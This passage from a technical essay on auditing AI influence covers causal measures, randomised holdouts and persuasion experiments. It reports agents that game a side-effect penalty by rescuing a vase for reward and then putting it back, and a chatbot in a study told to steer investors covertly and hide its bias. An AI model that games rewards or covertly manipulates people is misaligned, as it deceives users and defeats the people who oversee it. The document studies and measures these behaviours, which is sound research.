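In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Two of the three penalties that used the starting state as a baseline made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because they counted the person eating it as a change from that state. The researchers call this interference. A shopping assistant trained with such a penalty might discourage customers from changing their habits, even when they had their own good reasons to do so.

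With inaction as the baseline, the agents left the sushi alone, but a second world revealed a problem called offsetting. There, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it off the end and break it. Under several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. An adviser could do something similar by talking a patient into a treatment and later out of it. An audit that compared only the final outcomes would find no effect, so the audit should compare outcomes at several points in time.

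The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in these tests. However, it has to include a forecast of delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt is still intact one step later.

Naiff and Goel argue that some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should also close it. Undoing changes from long ago is more dangerous because other people may have made decisions based on them.

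### Predicting the world in which nobody reads the answer

Some AI designs predict what the world would be like without their output. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which answers questions as if nobody would read the answers. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides an answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares that answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read.

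The reward uses a proper scoring rule, under which the best forecast of a quantity F is its expected value. Since only erased answers earn a reward, the best answer is

o = E(F | erasure)

Nobody reads an erased answer, so the oracle can't earn more by making a prediction that brings about its own fulfilment.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

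The difference between 6 and 7.8 is the effect of publishing the prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have to predict 10.5, the only prediction that comes true once published (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to push the profit that high, but its answers still affect the world. An audit would therefore still find influence, and could measure it using the erasures as a ready-made holdout.

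Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first one might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A holdout in an audit can go wrong in the same way if people who don't receive an answer get one from another chatbot.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two linked causal graphs, one for the real world and one for a world in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the model that the AI uses for planning. Real users therefore never lose an answer, but an auditor has no real erasures to examine.

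Scientist AI, the goal-free predictor that Bengio's group is designing, at first took a similar approach. Under the 2025 plan, a user could ask how likely an event would be if the answer had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy of the system could then assess whether showing the answer would cause harm. But if the AI is certain that people will read the answer, the question conditions on something with probability zero. Any answer is then mathematically acceptable, and a system with hidden goals could exploit that freedom.

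Heitzig's simpler objection is that anyone who asks the question knows they will read the answer, so a prediction that assumes they won't read it describes the wrong world. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues instead treats the released answer as an intervention, which gives a well-defined prediction for each answer the system might release. An auditor could use such a system to estimate the divergence between the worlds with and without an answer, and wouldn't need to withhold any answers to do so, but the estimate would only be as good as the system's model of its readers.

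Several answers might each come true if announced. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. Heitzig would avoid the choice by reporting a range, which in simple cases runs from the no-information baseline to the self-fulfilling value. For the fictional company, the range would be 6 to 10.5, if investors respond to a range as they would to some number within it. Its width would show readers how much the announcement could affect the outcome.

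There is some evidence that people adapt to an AI's predictions. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. Participants didn't know that the AI made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because participants changed their behaviour, though to an observer the AI would have seemed to be getting better at prediction. Rising accuracy in an audit log could therefore be a sign of influence.

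### The effect of a single output

The firm can't use any of these measures to determine whether Tuesday's recommendation caused Tuesday's purchase. The manager received the recommendation, so nobody can observe what they would have done without it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) cites the statistician Paul Holland for the general point that only one potential outcome can be observed per case. Withholding Wednesday's recommendation wouldn't solve the problem, because prices may have changed and the manager remembers Tuesday.

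The data can still narrow down the answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, PN. This is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, in a case where both did happen. Let p be the probability of the outcome with the cause and q the probability without it. If there is no common cause, for example because of randomisation, then

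max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

Tian and Pearl show that nobody can improve these bounds without more data or assumptions.

Suppose in version 2 the adviser recommended option 1 and the person took it. If the alternative is the opposite recommendation, p is 0.82 and q is 0.18, so PN is between 78% and 100%. The two people described at the start, who respond identically in every experiment, are at the two ends of this range.

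The result is very different if the alternative is silence. In rounds where the adviser recommends option 1, the person would take option 1 82% of the time even without advice. Both p and q are then 0.82, and PN is between 0% and 22%. The recommendation has no effect on average in these rounds, but it may have changed the person's choice in some of them. If so, it moved the person towards option 1 in some rounds and away from it in equally many others.

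Recording more about each case can tighten the bounds, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows. If the auditor knows the person's leaning, the bounds for the comparison with silence become:

| The recommendation of option 1 | p | q | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the person's leaning | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0–12% |
| Went against the person's leaning | 0.82 | 0.10 | 88–100% |

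Averaged over both kinds of round, PN is between 9% and 21%, a range only a little narrower than before. But the auditor now has a fairly clear answer for Tuesday's purchase, whichever kind of round it was made in. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to cases where an auditor knows only part of the causal graph.

Assuming that an output never has the opposite of its usual effect on anyone can replace some of the missing data, because the lower bound is then the exact value. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. In the comparison with the opposite recommendation, it would mean that nobody rejects an option because the adviser recommended it, and PN would be exactly 78%. The assumption may be safe for a trusted adviser but not for an AI that some users distrust.

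When p is greater than q, the lower bound on PN equals 1 − q/p, so it exceeds 50% whenever the cause more than doubles the probability of the outcome. Courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl point out that the test is conservative, because failing it doesn't show that the cause was probably irrelevant. If a recommendation raises the probability of a bad purchase from 4% to 6%, PN could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

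Combining an experiment with ordinary records can reveal more than either does alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented numbers for a lawsuit over a drug. In the experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who didn't. The experiment alone implies a probability of at least 12.5% that a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it. In the ordinary records, where patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

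The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. The 28 non-users who died make up 1.4% of the 2,000 patients in the records, so, leaving aside sampling error, none of the users would have died without the drug, and it caused both deaths among them. Real data will rarely be this decisive, but an auditor could use the same method to combine a log of people who chose to consult an AI with an experiment on the same population. With the log alone, PN could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

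The effects of a single action become harder to trace as time passes. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, study questions such as how a patient would have fared under a different series of treatments. The usual method infers hidden circumstances from what actually happened, then replays events with a different action. After enough steps, the imagined patient may reach a state that could not lead to anything that happened to the real patient. The real patient's history then provides no information about what would happen next, and the prediction is the same for any patient in that state. Similarly, an auditor who describes the effects of one chatbot answer several months later may only be describing what usually happens to people who receive such an answer.

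## Running the experiment: randomising and withholding outputs

To compute causal information flow or the with-and-without divergence, an auditor has to know how people would behave if the system's output were different or missing. The most reliable way to find out is to randomly assign what each person receives. The calculations are short, and most of the work goes into decisions the auditor makes before the experiment starts.

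### Planning and assignment

The auditor should fix the outcome and the horizon (the time between the output and the measurement) before collecting any data. Someone who tests twenty outcomes at the 5% level can expect one of them to look significant even if the system has no influence. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that hid the AI-written summaries in Google's search results from some users. The registry entry, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists the three groups to compare, a two-week period, and the behaviour to record, such as clicks on links and time spent on the results page.

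The next decision is what to randomise:

- **Content.** Everyone receives an output, and the draw decides which one. This gives the causal information flow, with the draw's probabilities as the input distribution.
- **Release.** The system produces an output in every case, and the draw decides whether the person sees it. This gives the with-and-without divergence.
- **Both.** One draw decides whether to release an output, and another decides its content. This gives both measures from one experiment, but leaves fewer people in each group.

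When an output is randomly withheld, the system should still produce it and store it where the recipient can't see it. The auditor can then compare people who received a certain kind of output with people who would have received the same kind if it hadn't been withheld. Agarwal and Sen's software recorded which searches would have brought up a summary, so they could analyse those searches separately from the roughly 58% that had no summary to hide.

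The experimenter can randomise each output or each person. Randomising each output produces more data, but today's advice may still affect the person's choice tomorrow, when they are supposed to be in the silent group. Randomising each person avoids this problem, but one person's choices resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of choices by different people. Agarwal and Sen recorded 70,132 searches by 770 people in their two main groups. If any two searches by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the whole set would provide only as much information as about 7,000 independent searches.

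Whoever measures the outcome should do it the same way for every group. A chatbot that asks users what they decided can't collect answers from users who never saw it, so purchase records would be a better source. The auditor should also count people in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the output. If only half of them open a message, the effect in percentage points halves, and the effect in bits falls to about a quarter. These smaller figures still correctly measure the effect of releasing the message.

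### Transfer entropy when a coin picks the output

Randomisation also turns transfer entropy into a causal measure. Suppose a coin that is independent of everything in the past picks each recommendation. No common cause can then link the recommendation to the choice that follows, so

P(b | a, past) = P(b | do(a), past)

where "past" is the person's last k choices. Putting the right-hand side into the definition of transfer entropy gives

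T(A→B) = Σ P(past) Σ P(a) Σ P(b | do(a), past) log₂ [P(b | do(a), past) / Σ P(a′) P(b | do(a′), past)]

This is the causal information flow from recommendation to choice, computed separately for each history and then averaged over histories.

In the adviser example, a random recommendation matches the person's leaning half the time. In version 1 the person follows their leaning whatever the recommendation, so the choice agrees with the recommendation in 50% of rounds and the transfer entropy falls from 0.320 to 0 bits. In version 2 the choice still agrees with the recommendation in 82% of rounds, and the transfer entropy stays at 0.320 bits. The auditor can now distinguish the two versions with the same formula and the same kind of log, without knowing the person's leaning.

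The result holds only for the latest recommendation, so the auditor should use a source history of one step. Suppose a manager may have a lasting preference for supplier 1 that isn't in the log. If they bought from supplier 1 yesterday against the adviser's recommendation, they probably have that preference and will buy from supplier 1 again today. If they bought from supplier 1 on the adviser's recommendation, the preference is less certain. Yesterday's recommendation therefore helps to predict today's choice even once yesterday's choice is known, and even if the recommendation has no effect today.

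Randomising by coin flip also fixes the significance test. The false positives that Papadopoulos and Psannis found arose because both series drifted, and a series of coin flips with a fixed probability doesn't drift, even if users' behaviour does. To generate the surrogates, the auditor redraws the assignments by the experiment's own procedure and recomputes the measure each time. If the probability of release changed during the experiment, for instance from 50% to 90%, the probability used in the redraws has to change at the same point.

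### The Bayreuth experiment

A recent experiment on financial advice has nearly everything needed to compare the measures on real people. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants set up a savings plan with play money that converted into real pay. They first decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two fund providers that tracked the same fictional index. Provider A charged less for each purchase, and provider B took a smaller share at the end. Whatever the index did, provider A paid out more for anyone who invested 66 units or less, and provider B paid out more for everyone else, but this was hard to see without a calculation.

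A group of 300 people chose a fund without advice, and 63.7% picked the better one. Another 600 first talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and a random draw decided which provider it would promote. The chatbot had instructions to steer people subtly and never to reveal that it favoured one side. Of the people who talked to it, 87.2% chose the better fund when it promoted that fund, and 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one.

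The flow from content takes three steps, with both kinds of message equally likely:

1. On average, 60.8% of those who talked to the chatbot chose the better fund, which gives an entropy of 0.966 bits.
2. The entropies for the two kinds of message are 0.552 and 0.929 bits, which average 0.740 bits.
3. The flow is 0.966 − 0.740 = 0.226 bits.

The same arithmetic gives the divergence between advice and no advice:

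| Comparison | Shares choosing the better fund | Difference in points | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting the better fund or the worse one | 87.2% and 34.4% | 53 | 0.226 |
| Promoting the better fund or no advice | 87.2% and 63.7% | 24 | 0.056 |
| Promoting the worse fund or no advice | 34.4% and 63.7% | 29 | 0.063 |
| Both kinds of message pooled or no advice | 60.8% and 63.7% | 3 | 0.0006 |

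The 95% interval for the flow from content is about 0.17 to 0.28 bits. That flow is the only figure in the table that comes from a proper random draw. The researchers ran the group without advice on a different day from the chatbot group, and the two groups differed somewhat. For example, 13% of the chatbot group were pupils or students, compared with 4% of the group without advice. When Greubel and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, the effects of the two kinds of message became 22 and 30 points, which would be 0.045 and 0.067 bits. The imbalance doesn't seem to matter much here, but an auditor who can also randomise the release should do so.

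The last row of the table shows how a holdout can mislead. A company could withhold its chatbot from some customers, compare them with everyone else, and find almost no difference in the share of good choices. It might conclude that the chatbot has no influence, even though the chatbot's message changed the decisions of about half the people. The two kinds of message have opposite effects, which cancel when pooled. To avoid this, the auditor should sort the outputs by what they favour before looking at any outcomes, and compare each kind with silence separately.

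Cancellation can also happen between groups of people. Without advice, participants who invested 67 units or more chose the better fund 87.7% of the time, and those who invested less did so 28.1% of the time. With both kinds of message pooled, these rates were about 72% and 45%, so a chatbot that promoted a fund at random made the first group's choices worse and the second group's better. Within the two groups, the pooled comparison with silence gives 0.029 and 0.023 bits, around forty times the figure for everyone together. This split is valid because participants fixed their investment before they talked to the chatbot.

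The result also depends on which outcome is measured. If the researchers had recorded only which provider people chose, the pooled comparison would not have been near zero. About 19% of people chose provider A without advice, and about 35% did so after talking to the chatbot (both figures are calculated from the published shares).

The experiment had other groups too, which let an auditor compare the chatbot with human advisers:

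| Source of advice | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Flow from content, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.226 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.251 |
| People who work as financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 0.151 |
| Laypeople | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.079 |

The neutral chatbot moved choices by 53 points and the lay advisers by 31, but in bits the chatbot had almost three times as much influence. The group with professional advisers had only 200 investors, so its figure is less certain. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, yet knowing this didn't measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. An auditor therefore can't assume that a disclosure has dealt with the problem.

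### How many cases are needed

If an output has no influence, an estimate in bits multiplied by 2N ln 2 follows a chi-square distribution, where N is the number of independent cases. With a yes-or-no outcome and two equally large groups, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect when that product is expected to exceed its no-effect average by about 7.85. Solving for N gives

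N ≈ 5.7 / (bits to be detected)

Small effects therefore need large experiments:

| Effect to be detected | Bits | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the Bayreuth chatbot's advice | 0.226 | 25 |
| Withholding the Bayreuth advice to choose the better fund | 0.056 | 100 |
| Office program that raises late working from 45% to 55% | 0.007 | 800 |
| Pooled advice in Bayreuth, a change of 3 points | 0.0006 | 8,800 |
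| A change of 1 point, near 50% | 0.00007 | 79,000 |

The office program makes its suggestion to the same staff once a day, so a single office would need more than two years to collect 800 cases. Running the experiment in several offices at once would be quicker. The formula is rough for very small samples and for rare outcomes. If the outcome is a serious accident that happens in fewer than 1% of cases, an auditor should use an exact test on the counts.

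Small samples make this estimate too high, as they do with transfer entropy. With r possible outputs and c possible outcomes, the Miller–Madow correction puts the average excess at

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With two outputs, two outcomes and 600 people, chance alone would produce an excess of 0.0012 bits, which hardly affects a result of 0.226 bits. The pooled comparison's result of 0.0006 bits is smaller than the excess expected from chance in the Bayreuth data, so it gives no evidence of an effect.

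The bias grows quickly with the number of categories. An auditor who randomised 100 messages, sorted the outcomes into ten categories and had 1,000 participants would find about 0.64 bits of influence even if the messages did nothing. Getting the bias below 0.01 bits would take more than 64,000 participants. Subtracting the bias helps, but grouping the messages into a few kinds in advance works better. Contexts are also best grouped into a few kinds in advance, because analysing ten groups of people separately makes the bias ten times as large.

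A result near zero should also be reported with an upper limit on the influence. In Bayreuth the pooled advice changed the share of good choices by −3 points, but with this many people the true change could be from about −10 to +4. A change of −10 points would be roughly 0.007 bits, as much as for the office program. A provider who says that its system doesn't materially influence decisions should therefore show that the experiment was large enough to detect an influence that would matter.

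### Who can run it

The developer of an AI system can randomise any of its outputs, but often doesn't see what people do afterwards. A company that deploys the system, such as a bank with a customer chatbot, can link the outputs to what customers buy. Either could run the experiment cheaply, but might prefer not to know or publish the result. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg argues that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and back this up with monitoring and audits.

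An outsider can sometimes run the experiment without the company's help by changing what users see in their own browsers. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) did this with a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension picked an arrangement of the results at random. More than 80 people made about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss of clicks reached 66%.

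The researchers had an antitrust case in mind, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. They wanted to measure what *Performative Power* (2022) defines as a platform's ability to change what its users do:

PP = max over a of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here q is a case, such as one search. z₀(q) is its outcome under the current algorithm, and zₐ(q) is its outcome under an alternative algorithm, a. For a yes-or-no outcome, performative power is the largest share of cases whose outcome any single alternative would change.

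Unlike the pooled comparison in Bayreuth, performative power doesn't let changes in opposite directions cancel out. But nobody can observe the same case under both algorithms, so an experiment gives only a lower bound, the difference between the two average outcomes. If the present state in Bayreuth is no advice and the alternatives are the two kinds of message, performative power is at least 29%. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the link between this difference in averages and performative power depends on users not affecting each other. Because performative power is a maximum over alternatives, it also depends on which ones the auditor includes, much as potential influence does.

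*Performative Power* also uses earlier data on search advertising, where 2.3% of viewers clicked an advertisement in the second slot and moving it to the first slot added 0.48 percentage points. That 21% increase matters to an advertiser, but it corresponds to an information flow of less than 0.0002 bits. Detecting the increase would take about 34,000 views.

Agarwal and Sen used the same approach to test an AI system. Their browser extension removed Google's AI summaries for some users and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Among searches that would bring up a summary, 72% ended without a click on an ordinary result when the summary appeared, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. This difference corresponds to a causal information flow of 0.025 bits. The two groups behaved almost identically in searches with no summary to hide, as they should in a sound experiment. Agarwal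 and Sen later estimated that the summaries reduced clicks to outside sites by 39.8%.

Without the experiment, their data would have led to an overestimate of the effect. In the group that used Google as normal, 72% of searches with a summary ended without a click, compared with 50% of searches with no summary. Treating that difference as causal would give 0.037 bits, half as much again as the true effect, because the searches that get summaries differ in kind from those that don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) had only this kind of comparison. It found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, and it rightly makes no causal claim.

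Outsiders can run this kind of experiment only where they can intercept the system's outputs before users see them. Agarwal and Sen needed people who browsed with Chrome on a desktop computer, so their results may not apply to phones. They sent a third group to Google's conversational search page, but many of its members removed the browser extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed were probably unusual. The researchers therefore treat that group's results as exploratory.

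### Typical effects and how long they last

An auditor needs a rough idea of the likely effect to choose a sample size and a horizon. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The stronger models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so testing single messages could understate a chatbot's influence.

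When the researchers contacted people again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Much less of the effect remains when it is measured in bits. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 10 points is about 0.028 bits. When 40% of that shift is left, it is below 0.005 bits, about a sixth of the original. An auditor would need about 200 people to detect the effect on the same day and more than 1,200 a month later, plus enough to replace those who don't come back. Measuring after a month is still right if the decision that matters, such as a vote, is a month away.

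*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat with an AI about a neutral topic did, and AI persuaders moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI's influence is therefore about 13 points relative to the neutral chat, but under 5 relative to a skilled human.

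The AI lost its whole advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and to messages of about 50 words. So an auditor who replaces a long answer with a short one changes more than its conclusion. The auditor should match the answers in length and detail to isolate the effect of the conclusion, but leave them as they are to measure the effect of everything the system does.

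AI outputs can shift purchases even more than opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose among five books, so 20% would have picked a sponsored one by chance. In one condition 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.1% with a persuasive chatbot, a difference of 0.11 bits.

In most of these trials, the AI had instructions to persuade. The results therefore better reflect how much an AI can influence people than how much an assistant does when it is simply answering questions, and auditors of ordinary use should plan for smaller effects.

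### A simpler index

Sometimes an auditor can't set up separate groups but can ask people for a judgement before they see the output. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define an influence index for this situation:

influence index = agreement with the AI after the advice − agreement with the AI before it

Both terms are adjusted for the agreement that would occur by chance, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Campagner and colleagues applied the index to four studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis:

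| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays of the spine | 72% | 0.27 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 79% | 0.18 |
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 |
| MRI scans of the knee | 71% | 0.00 |

Doctors agreed with the AI about equally often on X-rays and MRI scans, but the advice increased their agreement only on X-rays. The two versions of the adviser differed in the same way, and measuring this difference with the index takes very little effort. The X-ray result is less certain than it looks, though, because it comes from seven doctors and twelve images.

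The index can still miss influence. In version 2 of the adviser example, the person relies on the adviser, but their choice agrees with the recommendation equally often whether or not they see it, so the index is 0. Randomising the recommendation solves this, because the unaided choice then agrees with it only half the time. The index becomes 0.64 in version 2 and stays at 0 in version 1.

The studies also had no group that gave a second judgement without seeing advice, so we can't tell whether some doctors changed their minds just from looking again. Asking for a first judgement may also make people stick to it, so the index could understate how much the AI would influence doctors who see its opinion straight away. The index is probably good enough for a small company that wants a first impression of its system's influence.

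### The cost of withholding answers

The main objection to a holdout is that people lose answers that might have helped them. If a system warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, withholding a random tenth of its warnings could kill someone, which rules out a holdout. The auditor can instead vary the wording of the warnings, or look for times when the system failed for unrelated reasons.

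For most outputs, it is less clear whether withholding them harms users, because nobody knows whether they help until someone has tested them. Hiding Google's summaries had no measurable effect on how satisfied people were with their searches or how easily they felt they found information. In Bayreuth, people who received no advice were nearly twice as likely to choose the better fund as those whose chatbot promoted the worse one. A company that refuses to run a holdout because it might harm customers is assuming that its system helps them.

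Randomising an output's content still gives people an answer, which withholding it doesn't, but it can be worse for them. The Bayreuth researchers could have a chatbot promote the worse fund because participants earned only about £4.46 on average, and more than half of that was a fixed fee. A bank couldn't do this with its customers' savings, but it could randomise between two answers its chatbot might have given anyway, or between two funds that suit the customer equally well.

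The auditor can also withhold fewer answers by making the holdout group smaller, although equal groups need the fewest cases overall. Detecting the office program's effect takes about 800 cases with equal groups, 400 of which get no suggestion. With a 5% holdout, it takes about 4,200 cases, but only 210 get no suggestion. A popular system has plenty of cases, so the smaller holdout is usually better.

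Consent is harder to settle. Agarwal and Sen asked participants for consent, and the software they installed was clearly meant to record their browsing. The researchers didn't tell participants what the software would change, because people who know a summary is missing may look for one. At the end, over 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. A company running a holdout on its own users could ask for consent in the same general terms and keep showing every answer to anyone who declines. The result would then apply only to those who agreed, which seems an acceptable limitation.

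## Estimating influence when outputs cannot be randomised

An AI system's operator may be able to use its existing logs as an experiment. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The operator can also record the full context behind each answer, which outside observers rarely see: the user's messages, the operator's hidden instructions, any documents the system looked up, and its settings. With that record, the system's own randomness can replace random assignment by an experimenter.

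### The randomness in ordinary answers

The argument has four steps.

1. The model computes the probabilities of possible answers from the context C, and a random number generator picks one. Nothing else affects the answer A.
2. The random numbers affect nothing except the answer, so any common cause of the answer and the person's choice has to act on the answer through C.
3. A person's hidden leaning, for example, can change the answer only by changing what the person types or what the system already knows about them, and both are part of C.
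4. Among cases with the same context, chance alone decides which answer appears. Therefore P(b | do(a), c) = P(b | a, c).

The context blocks every back-door path. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) states the same condition formally: given the logged context and the model, the output is independent of the user's unobserved state. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes ordinary use of such systems as a continuous supply of "micro experiments", each with one participant.

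Contexts rarely repeat, so an auditor usually can't compare two people who had the same one. Inverse-probability weighting solves this by using the probability of each output instead:

P(b | do(a)) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1/P(a | cᵢ), summed over the cases i with output a and outcome b

An output that had a 20% chance counts five times, because it also represents the four similar cases in which something else came up.

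Suppose the office program that suggests working late makes its decision at random, with a probability of 80% on deadline days and 20% on other days. A log of 1,000 days would look like this:

| Day | Output | Days | Late days | Probability of that output | Weighted late days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Suggestion | 400 | 360 | 0.8 | 450 |
| Other | Suggestion | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 |
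| Deadline | Silence | 100 | 80 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Other | Silence | 400 | 40 | 0.8 | 50 |

The weighted totals are 550 late days with the suggestion and 450 without it. Dividing by 1,000 gives 55% and 45%, the same rates the office would get by forcing the suggestion on or off, whereas the raw shares are 76% and 24%. The auditor doesn't need to know that deadlines matter, because the logged probabilities already account for the program's use of them. The auditor can use the 55% and 45% to compute the causal information flow for any input distribution.

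Netflix uses this kind of weighting to test how it chooses promotional material for members. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), a small share of traffic gets items drawn at random with known probabilities, which the company records. Netflix doesn't rely on its ordinary logs because its normal system shows some items far more often than others.

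A chatbot's operator can often get the probabilities from the model. The operator can also do without them by drawing a second answer from the same context and storing it where the user never sees it. If one answer recommends supplier 1 and the other supplier 2, the user was equally likely to see either. Athey and colleagues show that the auditor can then drop the pairs that agree and compare outcomes between the two remaining groups. In the office, the stored answer would differ from the real one on 32% of days, and those days would again give 55% and 45%. In general, this method gives more weight to contexts in which the output was uncertain.

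The stored answer also provides a check on other analyses. Nobody saw it, so it can't have affected anyone. If its content still helps predict what people did after the analysis controls for the answer they saw, the analysis is picking up differences between users or between other features of the answers.

### Answers that hardly vary

Weighting works badly when the output is nearly certain. In the office example, the 500 days with a suggestion provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted days. If the program made its suggestion on 99% of deadline days and 1% of other days, there would still be 500 such days, but they would provide only as much information as about 20 equally weighted days, because five of them would have half the total weight.

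If a model always gives its most probable answer, its outputs don't vary randomly, so there is no natural experiment to analyse. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias when analysts apply methods that rely on randomness to such systems. Athey and colleagues recommend dropping cases in which the probability of an output is too close to 0 or 1. This is sensible, but the result then applies only where the system could easily have answered differently. For example, an assistant that tells every user with chest pain to call an ambulance may influence those users a great deal, but analysts can't estimate how much from its log.

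An operator could add a little randomness for the audit. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that where it is added matters. One example evaluates a system that picks evenly among the ten most successful options. Logs that sampled successful options more often gave much more accurate estimates than logs that sampled all options equally, especially when there was little data. For an audit, this suggests varying the answers whose influence is in question and leaving out those the system would never give.

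### Texts that never repeat

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, so weights based on such numbers are useless. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) face this problem in *OTROPE*, where they use human ratings of one language model's answers to evaluate another model. They instead match answers by similarity of meaning, which beat the weighting methods in their tests.

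An auditor can simplify the problem by grouping answers by a feature, such as which supplier they recommend, and then needs only the probability P of that feature. They can estimate P by running the same model again on the logged context and classifying the new answers. Weights estimated from a fixed number of replays are too large on average, so Athey and colleagues propose continuing until the feature the user saw has come up r times. If that takes T replays, T/r equals the correct weight 1/P on average. With r = 5 and P = 0.2, the auditor should expect to need 25 replays.

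The replays have to use the same model version, instructions and settings as the original. A simple check is whether, in cases where about 30% of replays recommend supplier 1, about 30% of the answers users received also recommended it.

Grouping answers by a feature makes the estimate harder to interpret, because features tend to occur together. Answers that recommend supplier 1 may also be longer or friendlier, and the weighted estimate includes the effects of those differences. Athey and colleagues regard this combined effect as the relevant one for a company deciding whether to steer its system towards the feature. It also seems right for auditing a system as it stands, but not for finding out which part of a message caused the effect.

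Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, try to isolate the effect of a single feature of a text. They reanalysed an experiment in which 1,886 people rated randomly assigned biographies of politicians on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 7% of the ratings were for biographies that mentioned military service, and those biographies also differed from the rest in other ways. Their method has a language model reproduce each text and uses the model's internal representation to adjust for those other differences. It estimated that mentioning military service raised ratings by 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points from the same data.

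The spread is worrying because random assignment had already removed any link between the readers and the texts. All of it came from separating one feature of a text from the others. Imai and Nakamura assume that the feature can change while everything else that matters stays the same, and their method also failed in simulations that broke this assumption. It also requires random prompts and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it can't use the randomness in ordinary logs.

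An auditor may not know in advance which feature of an output matters. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the feature with the largest effect among those that are neither too rare nor too common in any context. The auditor should then measure that feature's effect on cases not used in the search, because the search tends to overestimate it.

### Users who choose their answers, and context that nobody logged

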